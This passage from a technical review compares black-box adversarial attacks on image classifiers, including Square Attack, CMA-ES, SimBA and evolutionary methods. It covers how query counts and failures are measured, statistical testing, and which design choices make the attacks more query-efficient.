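This also explains SimBA's low mean query count over successful attacks. If SimBA can only succeed in its first 1,000 or so queries, this mean can't be much higher than 1,000, no matter how many images it fails on.

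If each failure counted as 1,000 queries instead of 10,000, SimBA's charged mean would be about 775, less than half of Square Attack's 1,732. But in that comparison SimBA stops early, while Square Attack continues to 10,000 queries on its hardest images. Stopping Square Attack at 1,000 queries would also reduce its charged mean, but the attack would succeed on fewer images. Hansen and colleagues similarly warn that measures which include failed runs can depend heavily on when the program stops.

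### Failures as censored observations

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that it lies beyond some value. When an attack fails, q_i is censored at the budget, because we know only that it is greater than B. The mean over successes discards this information. The charged mean, which Tariolle and Yger call a censored mean, replaces the unknown value with B, so it is a lower bound on the true average. If even one image has no adversarial example within the distortion limit, the true average is infinite and cannot be measured with any budget.

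The success curve S(b) uses only what the attacker knows. An image whose attack fails stays in the denominator at every budget b up to B, so the curve doesn't drop the hard cases. It also doesn't depend on a single choice of budget, although it can't show what would happen after B.

The charged mean is the area above this curve:

charged mean = Σ [1 − S(b)], summed over b = 0, 1, …, B − 1.

If the attack needs 300 queries to succeed on an image, it hasn't yet succeeded at b = 0, 1, …, 299, so the image counts towards 300 terms of the sum. An image on which the attack fails counts towards all B terms.

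So if one attack's curve lies above another's up to budget B, that attack also has the lower charged mean at every budget up to B. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' curves, Square Attack is ahead of SimBA, and the gap is widest at small budgets. Stopping both attacks early would therefore leave Square Attack ahead.

If the curves cross, the better attack depends on the budget. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the curves for two versions of SimBA cross because the version that adds waves starts faster than the one that changes pixels but fails on more images. On CIFAR-10, Ilie and colleagues compared EvoBA with a random baseline that changes many pixels at once and starts again from the original image after each failure. The baseline averaged 161.2 queries per successful attack, fewer than EvoBA's 178.56, but it succeeded on only 69.5 per cent of images, while EvoBA succeeded on all of them.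 Counting each failure as 2,000 queries, the full budget, raises the baseline's mean to about 722.

Even so, the baseline succeeded more often at budgets below 112 queries. It is the better choice for an attacker limited to 100 queries, while EvoBA is better for one with 500. Neither average is enough to make both choices.

### What medians leave out

The median over all images is the number of queries at which the success curve reaches one half. If the attack fools more than half of the images, this median doesn't depend on the number of queries assigned to each failure. The median over successes alone can be very different when many attacks fail.

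*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports the same runs both ways, with a budget of 10,000 queries. These are some of its results for untargeted L2 attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks. NO SWITCH is a baseline that always follows the gradient of a substitute network, and RGF estimates the gradient from random directions.

| Network | Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Charged mean | Median over successes | Median over all images |
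|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet-272 | NO SWITCH | 39.8% | 152 | 6,077 | 21 | 10,000 |
| PyramidNet-272 | Square Attack | 99.8% | 767 | 786 | 435 | 436 |
| GDAS | SignHunter | 85.8% | 512 | 1,861 | 267 | 358 |
| GDAS | RGF | 98.9% | 889 | 989 | 667 | 714 |

On PyramidNet-272, NO SWITCH appears to need about one-twentieth as many queries as Square Attack when the median is taken over successful attacks. But it fails on most images, so its median of 10,000 queries over all images is only a lower bound.

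On GDAS, the mean and the median rank SignHunter and RGF differently, even when both count the failures. SignHunter's charged mean is nearly twice RGF's, but its median over all images is half as large. SignHunter succeeds sooner on a typical image but fails on many more of the difficult ones. The difficulty of those images strongly affects the charged mean but not the median.

A median over successful attacks can also rest on very few images. Alzantot and colleagues calculated their medians this way, and ZOO succeeded on only 18 of their 100 ImageNet images, so its median of 2.6 million queries describes those 18. The median over all 100 would exceed whatever query budget ZOO was given.

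Lapid and colleagues describe each query count as the median of 200 runs but don't explain how they treated failures. This matters little when the success rate is high. At 91 per cent, including the failures moves the median only from the 50th to the 55th percentile of the successful runs.

### Sampling error

A difference between two attacks may also come from the choice of test images. In one of Lapid and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, on Inception v3 with an L∞ limit of 6/255, QuEry Attack succeeded on 91.0 per cent of 200 images and Square Attack on 95.5 per cent. That is 18 failures against 9. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

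√[(0.910 × 0.090 + 0.955 × 0.045) / 200] ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

Square Attack's observed success rate is 4.5 points higher than QuEry Attack's, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 points in QuEry Attack's favour to 9.4 points in Square Attack's. If the attacks were equally successful, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

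QuEry Attack had the lower median query count in this test, 428 against 776. The two results are consistent, since an attack can need fewer queries on a typical image and still fail on more of the hard ones.

Large differences can arise by chance in smaller samples. Hansen and colleagues note that 4 successes in 15 attempts are not significantly different from none in 15 at the usual 5 per cent level.

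A few failures can also substantially change a charged mean, even in a large test. When Krone and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 photographs, RIBA failed on eight and Square Attack on four. With a budget of 10,000 queries, each failure adds 10 queries to the charged mean. RIBA's average rises from 239 to 317 and Square Attack's from 221 to 260, which widens the gap from 18 queries to 57. RIBA's four additional failures account for most of that gap, and Square Attack could easily have had more failures than RIBA on a different sample.

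### Pairing by image

The standard error above assumes that each attack was run on its own 200 images. If both attacks were run on the same images, a paired comparison can use more of the evidence. Suya and colleagues criticise evaluations that rely on overall success rates and query counts for ignoring how success varies between examples. The success curve has the same limitation, since it doesn't show whether two attacks failed on the same images.

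For success rates, the paired method is McNemar's test. It ignores the images on which both attacks succeeded or both failed, because these can't separate them. Let n₁ be the number of images on which only QuEry Attack failed and n₂ the number on which only Square Attack failed. If the attacks are equally good, each of these images is as likely to fall in one group as in the other. The difference in standard errors is then roughly

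(n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂).

With 18 failures for QuEry Attack and 9 for Square Attack, n₁ − n₂ is always 9, but n₁ + n₂ depends on how many failures the attacks share. If QuEry Attack also failed on all nine images that Square Attack failed on, the split is 9 to 0. The difference is then 3 standard errors, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is 0.4 per cent under an exact test. If the attacks share no failures, the split is 18 to 9, the difference is 1.7 standard errors and the probability is 12 per cent. Lapid and colleagues' table gives only the totals for each attack, so the evidence for Square Attack could be strong or weak.

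Pairing is even more useful for query counts, because one image may take 5 queries and another 5,000, and this variation can hide a consistent difference between attacks. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference in query count between two attacks on each image, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same attack.

Censoring complicates the signed-rank test. If one attack succeeds after 300 queries and the other fails after 10,000, the first clearly won, but the size of its lead is unknown. A sign test avoids this problem because it only counts how often each attack won. Images on which both attacks fail are treated as ties and dropped. The sign test is less sensitive than the signed-rank test, and neither measures how many queries an attacker would save.

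Suwandi and Yin found with a signed-rank test that GRAPE needed significantly fewer queries than every competing method. However, they paired the results of ten runs, not individual images. Their success curves use 50 images per dataset, so a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

### Repeating the attack with new seeds

Most of these attacks make random choices, so a second run on the same image can take a different number of queries. Suppose an attacker runs an attack R times on each of M images. If every run succeeds, or failures are charged the full budget, the variance of the overall average is

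τ²/M + σ²/(MR),

where τ² is the variance between images in their long-run average query counts and σ² is the variance between runs on the same image. More seeds reduce only the second term. Ten runs on 200 images are not equivalent to one run on 2,000.

Ilie and colleagues ran EvoBA ten times on the same 200 CIFAR-10 images. The average query count varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.87, about 3 per cent of the mean, so the attack's random choices had little effect on it. Because every run used the same images, the test did not measure how much the average would change with a different 200.

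The same applies to Square Attack's L2 average on ResNet-50, which had a standard deviation of 12 queries across ten seeds. If the standard deviation between images is about equal to the average of 638 queries, sampling 1,000 photographs adds a standard error of 638/√1,000, or about 20 queries. The true standard error is probably higher, because the median is only 163 queries and a minority of hard images raises the average.

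Running an attack on each image with several random seeds can also show whether its failures are permanent, which a single run can't. Square Attack failed on 7.1 per cent of images in the Inception v3 test. If it fails on the same images every time, further runs only waste queries. If instead every image has an independent 7.1 per cent chance of failure on each run, a second run would leave only 0.071², or 0.5 per cent, of the images unsolved.

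## Whether keeping several candidates saves queries

Square Attack is a random search, so it has the same structure as the simplest evolution strategy. The table compares Square Attack with the (1+1) strategy used in the tests in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019).

| | (1+1) strategy | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates held | One | One |
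| Random change | Shifts every value being searched | Recolours one square |
| Size of the change | Doubles after a success, shrinks by 16% after a failure | Follows a fixed schedule |
| New candidate scores the same | Keeps it | Rejects it |

The difference between "evolution" and "random search" is therefore partly one of name. The disagreement is over three additions to this loop: keeping several candidates, combining them, and using their scores to learn where to sample next.

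### What a generation costs

Suppose that a random change improves the current image with probability p, and that all improvements are equally large. An attacker who tests λ changes one after another, keeping each one that helps, makes λp improvements on average. An attacker who tests λ changes to the same image and keeps only the best makes at most one improvement, with probability 1 − (1 − p)^λ.

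With ten queries and p = 0.2, the sequential attacker expects 2 improvements, while the attacker that tests a generation of children expects 0.89. With p = 0.01, they expect 0.100 and 0.096. Testing a generation wastes many queries when improvements are common and almost none when they are rare, but in this simple model it never produces more expected improvements than the sequential attack. To save queries, a population has to find unusually large improvements, combine several helpful changes, or use the scores to make better changes later.

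### Tests of population size

Alzantot and colleagues tried several population sizes for GenAttack on 20 images and chose six as a compromise between the number of generations and the number of queries. An attacker who cares only about queries might do better with a smaller population, and 20 images are too few to find the best size precisely.

The results for EvoBA are clearer. Ilie and colleagues attacked 200 MNIST images with three generation sizes, and every attack succeeded. The number of generations in the table is the number of queries, minus one for the original image, divided by the number of children per generation.

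| Children per generation | Mean queries | Generations | Changed pixels | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 301 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 3.69 |
| 20 | 549 | 27.4 | 26.9 | 3.58 |
| 40 | 894 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 3.33 |

Quadrupling the number of children per generation reduced the number of generations by only a quarter, so the query count almost tripled. However, using more children led to a smaller change to the image. On ImageNet, increasing the number of children from 15 to 20 raised the mean query count from 1,242 to 1,413 and reduced the number of changed values from 247 to 211.

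One MNIST result that seems to favor larger generations is poor evidence, because at least one of the figures reported for 30 children must be wrong. When EvoBA changed two pixels per generation, it needed 313 queries with 20 children and 265 with 30. At 30 queries per generation, 265 queries allow only about nine generations, or 18 changed pixels, but the paper reports 38.6.

These tests provide little evidence about populations that spread across an image, because all of EvoBA's children recolour the same pixel. They also can't be extended to a single child, because EvoBA always replaces the parent and would then accept every random change, good or bad.

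Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven population methods at default settings, each with a much larger population of 500 candidates. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 0.1 and a light penalty on distortion, success rates ranged from 26 to 61 per cent. In tests by Krone and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on more than 99.8 per cent of images with an average of 147 queries, under an L∞ limit less than a third as large. The networks differ, but a population of 500 uses more than three times that many queries in its first generation.

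Without the distortion penalty, all seven methods have a mean "first success" of 1.0 at that limit, with no variation. Zarzecki and Arabas describe this column as a query count, but it makes more sense as a count of generations. If so, every success came from the initial random candidates, before any evolution.

One result in the same paper supports searching widely. Zarzecki and Arabas ran a simple local search on the same images with many random seeds and found different successful perturbations each time, of varying quality, so the problem has many local optima. This matters to an attacker who wants the smallest possible change, but one who needs any change within a fixed limit may benefit from the many solutions, since a single search only has to reach one of them.

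Keeping a population worked better than keeping one candidate in one comparison that gave both methods the same number of evaluations. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) compared an evolutionary algorithm with a local search that kept one candidate and restarted after 1,000 evaluations without progress. On MNIST, the evolutionary algorithm improved faster and had significantly higher success rates on some digits, such as 3 and 5. However, both methods searched the inputs of a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a digit. That space is much smaller and smoother than the space of pixel changes, so the result may not carry over to attacks on a given image.

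### CMA-ES against two single-candidate methods

Qiu and colleagues set out to test whether a population helps, and their results are the strongest in its favor. They compared CMA-ES, which used 25 candidates per generation, with a (1+1) strategy and a version of NES that draws one random sample per step. All three searched the same tiles and tried to lower the true class's probability. These are the untargeted results on ImageNet, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

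| Network | Method | Success rate | Mean over successes | Charged mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | (1+1) | 80.2% | 38 | 2,006 | 3 |
| VGG-16 | NES | 94.9% | 332 | 829 | 3 |
| VGG-16 | CMA-ES | 100% | 156 | 156 | 3 |
| Inception v3 | (1+1) | 69.5% | 114 | 3,127 | 32 |
| Inception v3 | NES | 86.9% | 528 | 1,766 | 71 |
| Inception v3 | CMA-ES | 98.9% | 346 | 451 | 53 |
| ResNet-50 | (1+1) | 70.7% | 89 | 2,994 | 17 |
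| ResNet-50 | NES | 89.8% | 533 | 1,496 | 19 |
| ResNet-50 | CMA-ES | 99.9% | 281 | 294 | 21 |

On VGG-16, the (1+1) strategy has the lower mean query count over successful attacks, but the higher mean when its failures are counted as using the full budget. The medians barely differ because many images are so easy to attack. On ResNet-50, CMA-ES succeeded on half of the images within 21 queries, before it had finished its first generation or used the scores to adjust its search.

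The advantage of CMA-ES grows as the task gets harder. Qiu and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 test at five distortion limits.

| L∞ limit | (1+1) success | NES success | CMA-ES success | (1+1) charged mean | CMA-ES charged mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% | 8,010 | 3,219 |
| 0.03 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% | 5,245 | 701 |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% | 2,994 | 294 |
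| 0.07 | 86.4% | 96.6% | 100% | 1,417 | 125 |
| 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% | 495 | 60 |

In targeted attacks on the same network, CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1 per cent of images, the (1+1) strategy on 6.2 per cent and NES on 4.2 per cent.

The population can't explain all of these large differences. NES and the (1+1) strategy both hold one candidate, yet at a limit of 0.05 the gap between them is wider than the gap between NES and CMA-ES on all three networks. On ResNet-50, the first gap is 19 percentage points and the second is 10. CMA-ES also differs from both in ways other than its population, and Qiu and colleagues say further work is needed to confirm that the population is responsible.

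The (1+1) strategy also seems to have stalled. Its successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 88.5 queries on average, so at most 9 per cent of them can have needed more than 1,000. A search still making progress should have produced many late successes, but this one spent thousands of queries on each remaining image and almost never succeeded.

The way the attack enforced the distortion limit may explain the poor result. Qiu and colleagues drew the starting values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and clipped them to the range from −0.05 to 0.05, which puts about 96 per cent of them at one end of that range. If the algorithm stores the unclipped values, a value of 0.8 must fall by more than 0.75 before the image changes. Repeated failures shrink the steps, so fewer pixels change and the search can stall.

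There is some evidence that this kind of clipping increases the number of queries needed. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* points out that clipping creates flat regions where different candidates produce the same image. In that paper's targeted CIFAR-10 tests, a diagonal version of CMA-ES needed an average of 984 queries with clipping and 840 with a smooth formula that keeps every value inside the limit. The effect could be larger for a method with one candidate and shrinking steps.

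### The same comparison with a stronger single-candidate search

Meunier and colleagues used a smooth formula of this kind. They searched for a list of unrestricted numbers τ, one for each tile and colour channel, and changed the image by ε tanh(τ), which always lies between −ε and ε. They tried different optimisers with the same tiles and objective. The table gives their results for Inception v3 with 50 tiles along each side, a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The charged means are calculated from their success rates and average query counts. Those averages must cover successful attacks only, since random sampling failed on most images but averaged only 527 queries.

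| Method | Success rate | Mean over successes | Charged mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 38.2% | 527 | 6,381 |
| Differential evolution | 76.0% | 699 | 2,931 |
| (1+1), normal mutations | 92.8% | 661 | 1,333 |
| (1+1), Cauchy mutations | 97.3% | 510 | 766 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 623 | 745 |
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 705 |

A Cauchy distribution resembles a normal one but produces very large values far more often. This helps because the best perturbations tend to lie at the distortion limit, and tanh(τ) is close to 1 only when τ is large (0.76 at τ = 1, 0.995 at τ = 3). An occasional large jump in τ can take a perturbation value almost to the limit in one step.

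Switching from normal to Cauchy mutations saved far more queries than switching from the Cauchy (1+1) strategy to full CMA-ES. Differential evolution keeps a population but did worse than both single-candidate strategies, so a population isn't enough by itself to save queries. Meunier and colleagues suggest that differential evolution moves too slowly towards distant values of τ.

Meunier and colleagues repeated the test with an objective close to the margin, the highest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability. The Cauchy (1+1) strategy then succeeded on 98.8 per cent of images with an average of 347 queries, and full CMA-ES succeeded on 99.4 per cent with an average of 491. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, the averages rise to about 463 and 548, so the small advantage of CMA-ES disappears. On VGG-16 with the original objective, the single-candidate method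 needed far fewer queries than CMA-ES, 67 against 219, and both succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of images.

The two groups' results on ResNet-50 suggest that Qiu and colleagues used a weak (1+1) strategy. Their CMA-ES succeeded on 99.9 per cent of images with an average of 281 queries, close to the 100 per cent and 270 queries for Meunier and colleagues' version. But their (1+1) strategy succeeded on only 70.7 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent for Meunier and colleagues'. Cauchy mutations can't explain the whole difference, because on Inception v3 Meunier and colleagues' (1+1) strategy succeeded on 92.8 per cent even with normal mutations, compared with 69.5 per cent for Qiu and colleagues'. Most of the tenfold saving that Qiu and colleagues found for CMA-ES in their untargeted ResNet-50 test probably comes from comparing it with a weak (1+1) strategy.

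CMA-ES still has an advantage on hard tasks. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, Meunier and colleagues' full CMA-ES succeeded on 80.4 per cent of Inception v3 images, and their Cauchy (1+1) strategy succeeded on 72.1 per cent. In targeted attacks with a budget of 100,000 queries, full CMA-ES succeeded on every image, averaging 6,662 queries. The (1+1) strategy succeeded on 83.2 per cent, and its average is about 24,900 queries if each failure is counted as the full 100,000.

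Diagonal CMA-ES, which *EvolBA* (2024) uses for label-only attacks, can't learn which values to move together, so comparing it with full CMA-ES helps to isolate the effect of that learning. In Meunier and colleagues' targeted test, the diagonal version succeeded on 94.0 per cent of images, between the (1+1) strategy and full CMA-ES. Learning which values to move together seems to have raised the success rate by about six percentage points in that test and by half a point in the untargeted one. The remaining difference between diagonal CMA-ES and the (1+1) strategy could come from the population, the averaging or the learned step sizes.

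### Square Attack against CMA-ES

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with full CMA-ES at the same distortion limit.

| Task | Square Attack failures | Square Attack mean | CMA-ES failures | CMA-ES mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untargeted | 0.0% | 31 | 0.1% | 219 |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 0.0% | 73 | 0.0% | 270 |
| Inception v3, untargeted | 0.3% | 197 | 0.8% | 630 |
| Inception v3, targeted | 0.0% | 4,584 | 0.0% | 6,662 |

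Square Attack used fewer queries on every task, but its lead shrank from a factor of seven on the easiest to about one and a half on the hardest. This is to be expected, because scoring a whole generation before moving on wastes more queries when almost any change helps.

However, the comparison doesn't show that one candidate is better than several. The CMA-ES figures come from Meunier and colleagues' paper, so the images differ. The objectives differ too, and using the CMA-ES result for the margin-like objective reduces Square Attack's lead on Inception v3 from 3.2 times to 2.5. The moves differ most, since CMA-ES adjusts a fixed grid of tiles, while Square Attack starts from stripes and places squares anywhere.

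In another test on ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the same single-candidate search but scattered each change over random pixels instead of a square, with a random sign for every value. It still succeeded on every image but needed an average of 401 queries, more than CMA-ES. Square Attack's lead on that network therefore depends on its square-shaped changes.

Keeping ten candidates saved no queries in the fairest available comparison, in which both methods made the same kind of changes to the image. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* tested a method that keeps ten candidates, called particles, and proposes square-shaped changes like those of Square Attack, which keeps only one candidate. On Inception v3, the ten-particle method failed on 1.2 per cent of images and used an average of 226.8 queries, while Square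 Attack failed on 0.3 per cent and used 197. The Square Attack figures match those Andriushchenko and colleagues published, so the two methods may have been tested on different images.

### Candidates that persist

Consensus-based optimisation also offers a way to test whether it helps to keep candidates from one round to the next. Each round calculates a consensus point c, which is an average of the particles weighted towards the best ones:

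c = Σ x_i exp(−αf(x_i)) / Σ exp(−αf(x_i)).

Here f is the quantity to minimise, and a larger α gives the best particles more weight. Each particle then moves towards the consensus point c, with random noise proportional to its distance from c. Particles far from c therefore keep exploring, while those near it move less. A related method, consensus hopping, replaces all the particles in every round with new ones drawn around c, so it carries forward only one point.

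In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.05, persistent particles and consensus hopping both succeeded on every image. The persistent particles needed an average of 494 queries, and consensus hopping needed 1,833. NES, which carries forward one point as consensus hopping does, needed 1,823.

This is weaker evidence for keeping several candidates than it looks, because the methods also use their queries differently. Each had 50 particles, but the persistent version scored only ten of them per step, so it could take five times as many steps with the same number of queries. That could account for the whole 3.7-fold difference. The persistent version also adapts its noise to the spread of the particles, while consensus hopping uses a fixed amount.

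The persistent particles also lost their advantage on a harder task, targeted attacks on ImageNet, where they did worst of the methods compared. Consensus hopping and NES performed about equally. In tests by Meunier and colleagues, however, CMA-ES gained most on hard tasks. Learning how to sample may therefore matter more on hard images than keeping candidates far apart.

### Running time and batches

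Evaluating candidates in parallel saves time rather than queries. In the laptop test by Ilie and colleagues, EvoBA took 1.91 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about 11 milliseconds per query, while SimBA took 26.15 seconds per image, or about 127 milliseconds per query.

Much of that gap may come from the fixed time it takes to call the program, which a batch incurs only once. SimBA took 93 seconds per image on MNIST, where it failed on 44 per cent of the images. If the failed attacks tried every pixel in both directions, it averaged about 800 queries per image, at 116 milliseconds per query. That is close to its time per query on CIFAR-10, even though the MNIST network, LeNet, is tiny compared with the CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-50. Network size seems to have barely affected the time per query, so the result may not hold for software that handles single images efficiently.

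An attacker who queries a remote service could also save time by sending images in batches. If each request takes a tenth of a second, 180 separate requests take 18 seconds, while six batches of 30 take 0.6 seconds plus the time to process the images.

Batches also make it less obvious where the query count should stop. If the third image in a batch of 30 fools the classifier, an attacker who sends images one at a time has used three queries in that generation, while one who sends the whole batch at once has used 30.

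EvoBA's printed algorithm stops at the first successful child, but its published results are consistent with counting every child in the final generation. Ilie and colleagues give the average query count for each of ten runs on 200 CIFAR-10 images. If every attack used one query on the original image and then whole generations of 30, each average must equal 1 plus a multiple of 30/200, or 0.15. Nine of the ten averages fit this exactly, and the tenth fits after rounding. Stopping at the first success would have saved up to about 15 queries per image on average, or 8 per cent. On MNIST with 40 children, it would have saved at most about 20 of the 894 queries, so larger generations would still use more queries.

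GenAttack's counts appear to follow the same rule, since its medians of 996 queries on MNIST and 804 on CIFAR-10 are exactly 166 and 134 generations of six. Its algorithm scores the whole population every generation, including the best candidate copied unchanged from the previous one. If the published counts include those repeated queries, storing that candidate's score would reduce the medians to about 831 and 671 without changing the attack. Qiu and colleagues must have counted differently, because a median of three queries for CMA-ES is impossible if every generation counts as 25.

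Confusing iterations with queries would cause a much larger error. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares Square Attack on CIFAR-10 with a method that uses ten candidates per iteration, and gives averages of 471 for Square Attack and 597 for the other method. If these are iterations, the second method used about 5,970 queries. It also changed the images less, with an average L2 distance of 1.67 compared with 9.85, so even a corrected count wouldn't isolate the effect of the population.

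### A cleaner test

A better experiment would add one feature at a time to Square Attack, keeping the images, starting stripes, objective and square moves the same.

| Change to the search | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| One parent with 1, 5, 10 or 50 children | The cost of waiting for a generation |
| Several parents instead of one, with the same number of children | The value of keeping different candidates |
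| Crossover between those parents | The value of combining changes |
| Square positions and colours drawn from a learned distribution | The value of learning from earlier scores |

The parent should survive whenever it beats its children, because otherwise harmful changes will be accepted when generations are small. The size of the squares should depend on the number of queries, not generations, so that a larger population doesn't also get a slower schedule. Each population size also needs its own tuning, since the best square size with one child per generation may not be the best with 50.

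A useful control would be to run several independent Square Attacks on the same image with one shared query budget. These runs also keep different candidates but exchange no information. If a population did no better, its benefit would come from having several chances at a good starting point, which an attacker can get without crossover or selection.

The test should include targeted attacks and small distortion limits as well as the usual untargeted attacks. At a distortion limit of 0.05, Square Attack fools an undefended ResNet-50 on half of the images within 11 queries, and that is too few for a population of ten to evolve much.

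## How much depends on the pattern, the starting image and the objective

Square Attack and the (1+1) strategy use nearly the same rule for keeping changes, yet their query counts differ widely. Any difference not due to this rule must come from the changes they try, the starting image, or the objective they minimize. Researchers can test this by fixing the rule and varying the other parts.

### Squares, signs and stripes

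Andriushchenko and colleagues ran such a test on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Every version kept a change only if it reduced the margin, and every version succeeded on all the images, so failures don't distort the averages.

| Pixels changed | Random signs | Starting image | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
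| Scattered | One per value | Uniform noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Uniform noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
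| Square | One per colour channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Changing the pattern but not the rule reduced the mean number of queries from 401 to 73. Using one sign per channel reduces queries by 15 per cent when the pixels are scattered but by 52 per cent when they form a square, because neighbouring pixels are more likely to need the same change.

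The starting image matters mostly for images that are easy to attack. When the attack changed scattered pixels, starting from stripes cut the median number of queries from 132 to 48 but left the mean about the same. When it changed squares, starting from stripes cut the median by 15 queries and the mean by 18. A reduction of that size makes a large difference for an image that takes 26 queries but almost none for one that takes 1,000.

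The L2 version depends even less on its starting image. It averaged 616 queries when started from its usual grid and 655 when started from stripes. Choosing the signs inside each pattern independently raised the average much more, to 1,050, and increased the failure rate from 0.7 to 3.3 per cent.

### The convolution argument

Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small grid of s × s weights. At each position in the image, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds the results. If an attacker changes pixels by at most ε, the output at that position can change by at most

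ε Σ |w_ij|,

summed over the weights that lie on changed pixels. The bound is largest where the whole filter fits inside the changed area. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square (or the nearest shape to one) holds the most filter positions. A 6 × 6 square holds 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter. Rectangles of the same area hold fewer: 14 for 4 × 9, 10 for 3 × 12 and none for 2 × 18.

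The proof covers only the largest possible change in the first layer. Suppose a filter detects vertical edges by subtracting its left column from its right. Adding the same amount to every pixel under it doesn't change its output, so a uniform square affects this filter only at the square's left and right borders. Reaching the bound would require pixel changes whose signs match those of the filter's weights, which the attacker doesn't know. The argument therefore supports squares but not uniform colour inside them, and it doesn't cover later layers or the final label.

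The test of rectangles changed size as well as shape, so some of the gap between 93 queries and 73 may come from size. Each side of a rectangle was the square's side multiplied by a random number from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The average area matches the square's, but about half of the rectangles have less than 40 per cent of it.

Square Attack also succeeded on every image against three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters leave gaps between the pixels they sample. It needed an average of 48 to 86 queries. There was no scattered-pixel version for comparison, so it is unclear whether the attack succeeded because it used squares.

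### The size and colour of the squares

The learned size and colour controllers of Yatsura and colleagues made a large difference to targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet networks with an L∞ limit of 0.05. The success rates below are 100% minus the share of images on which each attack failed.

| Network | Query budget | Hand-designed sizes, uniform colours | Learned sizes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
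| ResNet-50 | 2,500 | 19% | 64% |
| ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 55% | 84% |
| VGG-16 | 2,500 | 31% | 78% |
| VGG-16 | 5,000 | 77% | 95% |
| Inception v3 | 2,500 | 9% | 23% |
| Inception v3 | 5,000 | 23% | 36% |

These gains would probably be smaller against a good fixed schedule. The hand-designed version used the starting square size that Andriushchenko and colleagues chose for targeted attacks with 100,000 queries, which may be a poor choice for short attacks. In untargeted attacks, the learned controllers helped mainly at small query budgets, and on Inception v3 they did slightly worse from 2,500 queries onwards.

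The size of the squares seems to matter more than their colour. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, learned sizes lowered the accuracy after 500 queries from 80.6 to 76.9 per cent, and adding learned colours had no further effect. On another, the colour controller sampled black and white, which move all three channels in the same direction, about 18 per cent of the time each, compared with 12.5 per cent under uniform sampling. But using only black and white squares on ResNet-50 raised Square Attack's average from 73 queries to 129.

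### How much of QuEry Attack is its stripes

QuEry Attack starts with 70 striped images and breeds new ones only if none of them succeeds. A median of 70 queries or fewer therefore means that random stripes alone produced at least half of its successes. Lapid and colleagues report such a median in 18 of their 26 tests, and in eight of those it is a single query. In three more tests, the median falls within the first generation of new images. The highest median, 741, allows only about ten generations. Lapid and colleagues note that the attack sometimes succeeds during initialisation and call the stripes "highly potent".

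Most of these medians therefore aren't evidence that selection or crossover helps, or that an attack is better than Square Attack, which starts from the same kind of image. On VGG-16 with a limit of 12/255, Lapid and colleagues report a median of 1 query for QuEry Attack and 5 for Square Attack. But Andriushchenko and colleagues measured a median of 1 for Square Attack on the same network design at almost the same limit. The four-query gap is more likely due to differences in software, query counting or choice of images than to a better attack.

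Meunier and colleagues found that classifiers are similarly vulnerable to random tiles. They randomly shifted each tile up or down by the full ε and submitted the result once. At ε = 0.05, this often fooled the classifier without any search. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks and every ε they tried. Inception v3 was harder to fool than VGG-16 and ResNet-50, perhaps because it combines filters of several sizes.

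Two results on Inception v3 show how much the pattern matters without selection. Random stripes fooled the classifier on half of the ImageNet photographs within 22 queries at a limit of 12/255. In the random sampling test by Meunier and colleagues, the classifier was fooled on only 38.2 per cent of images with 10,000 queries at a slightly looser limit. That test drew tile values from between −ε and +ε, so few of them reached the full ε. The two tests used different images, but the images hardly differ enough to explain such a large gap.

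The selection rule still matters when the pattern is weak. With the same tiles and budget, the (1+1) strategy with Cauchy mutations succeeded on nearly all the images.

### Corners and smaller search spaces

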